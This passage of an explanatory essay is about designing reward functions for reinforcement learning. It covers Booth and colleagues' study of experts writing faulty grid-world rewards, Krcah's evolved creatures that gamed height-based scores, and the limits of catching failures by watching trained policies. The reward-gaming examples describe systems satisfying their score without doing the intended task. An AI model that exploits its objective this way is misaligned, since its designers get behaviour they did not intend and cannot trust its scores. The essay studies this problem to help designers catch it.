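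Nobody has shown that rankings are this unstable for robots, and a walking robot is far more complex than a grid with four reward values. There is related evidence that tuning can fit a reward to one particular machine. The 12-term reward that Kim and colleagues tuned for one four-legged robot worked poorly on another that was twice as heavy.

### Thirty experts design a reward

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people design rewards for the same grid world. They came from four American research universities. Most were doctoral students, seven were advanced undergraduates, and all had either used reinforcement learning in research or taken a course that covered it in depth. Each had about an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and those whose agents finished in the top ten earned a $10 bonus.

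Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy did not do the task properly in every layout of the grid. Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each reward directly, so a weak learning algorithm cannot explain the result.

Most participants (83%) judged each situation separately, while only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. One of the 83% set the reward to 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. This order of preference seems reasonable, but the best policy under this reward is to drink forever. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.3 at every step without ever eating. If it sets off for the food, it may become thirsty on the way and receive −1 at every step until it gets back.

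Almost all of them also added rewards for intermediate steps, although every available algorithm could learn from the true score alone. On average, they each tried about four rewards.

Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants (68%) overfitted their rewards. This figure is weaker than it sounds, because it counts anyone who had tried and rejected a reward that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. For someone who tried four rewards, the final choice was compared with three rejected rewards under each of three algorithms, and doing clearly worse in any of these nine comparisons counted as overfitting. The test also did not use the algorithm and settings that the participant had chosen. It does show that people often rejected a reward that would have worked better with another learner.

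Professional designers have more than an hour and can ask colleagues for help, but they face harder problems than a grid with four numbers to fill in.

### Can the designer just watch and correct?

Designers do seem to catch blatant reward failures by watching the trained policy in simulation and correcting the reward before the machine goes into service. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, and they suggest that trial and error is the reason, since a designer who saw a car driving in circles would change the reward. Researchers also noticed the flipped brick and the hovering hand, but these collections can only contain failures that somebody noticed.

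A correction can also introduce a new fault. Lehman and colleagues describe how Peter Krcah evolved simulated creatures to jump, scoring each by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that scored well without moving. He then changed the score to the height reached by the block that had started lowest. Some creatures grew a heavy head on top of a long pole, fell over and swung the foot of the pole into the air. Their scores were almost ten times as high as before, but they still could not jump. Krcah found both faults by watching the creatures, and had to inspect them again after correcting the first.

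A designer who watches a policy also learns little about how it behaves in conditions they didn't try. In Booth and colleagues' study, 25 of the 30 rewards were correct when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 were correct in every layout. A designer who checked only the easy layouts would have approved 11 faulty rewards. Testing a drone only in calm air would be a similar mistake.

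Sometimes an observer needs special knowledge to recognize a failure. The tokamak policy did what its reward specified, and the plasma was stable, but the physicists objected because they knew what the coils were for and how much strain the structure could take. A machine-learning engineer who saw only the plasma's shape and current would have had no reason to intervene.

Knox and colleagues suggest that designers check any suspicious behaviour by taking a recorded run, removing the behaviour while changing as little else as possible, and comparing the returns of the two versions. If the original run scores higher, the reward encourages the behaviour. This is similar to Ng's comparison with a human pilot, but it doesn't require a pilot.

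Rare accidents are the hardest to detect by observation. To be 95% confident that a car crashes less than once in 75,000 km, an observer would have to see it drive about 225,000 km without a crash. Before training starts, however, the designer can use three returns and one division to calculate the crash rate that the car's reward function tolerates.
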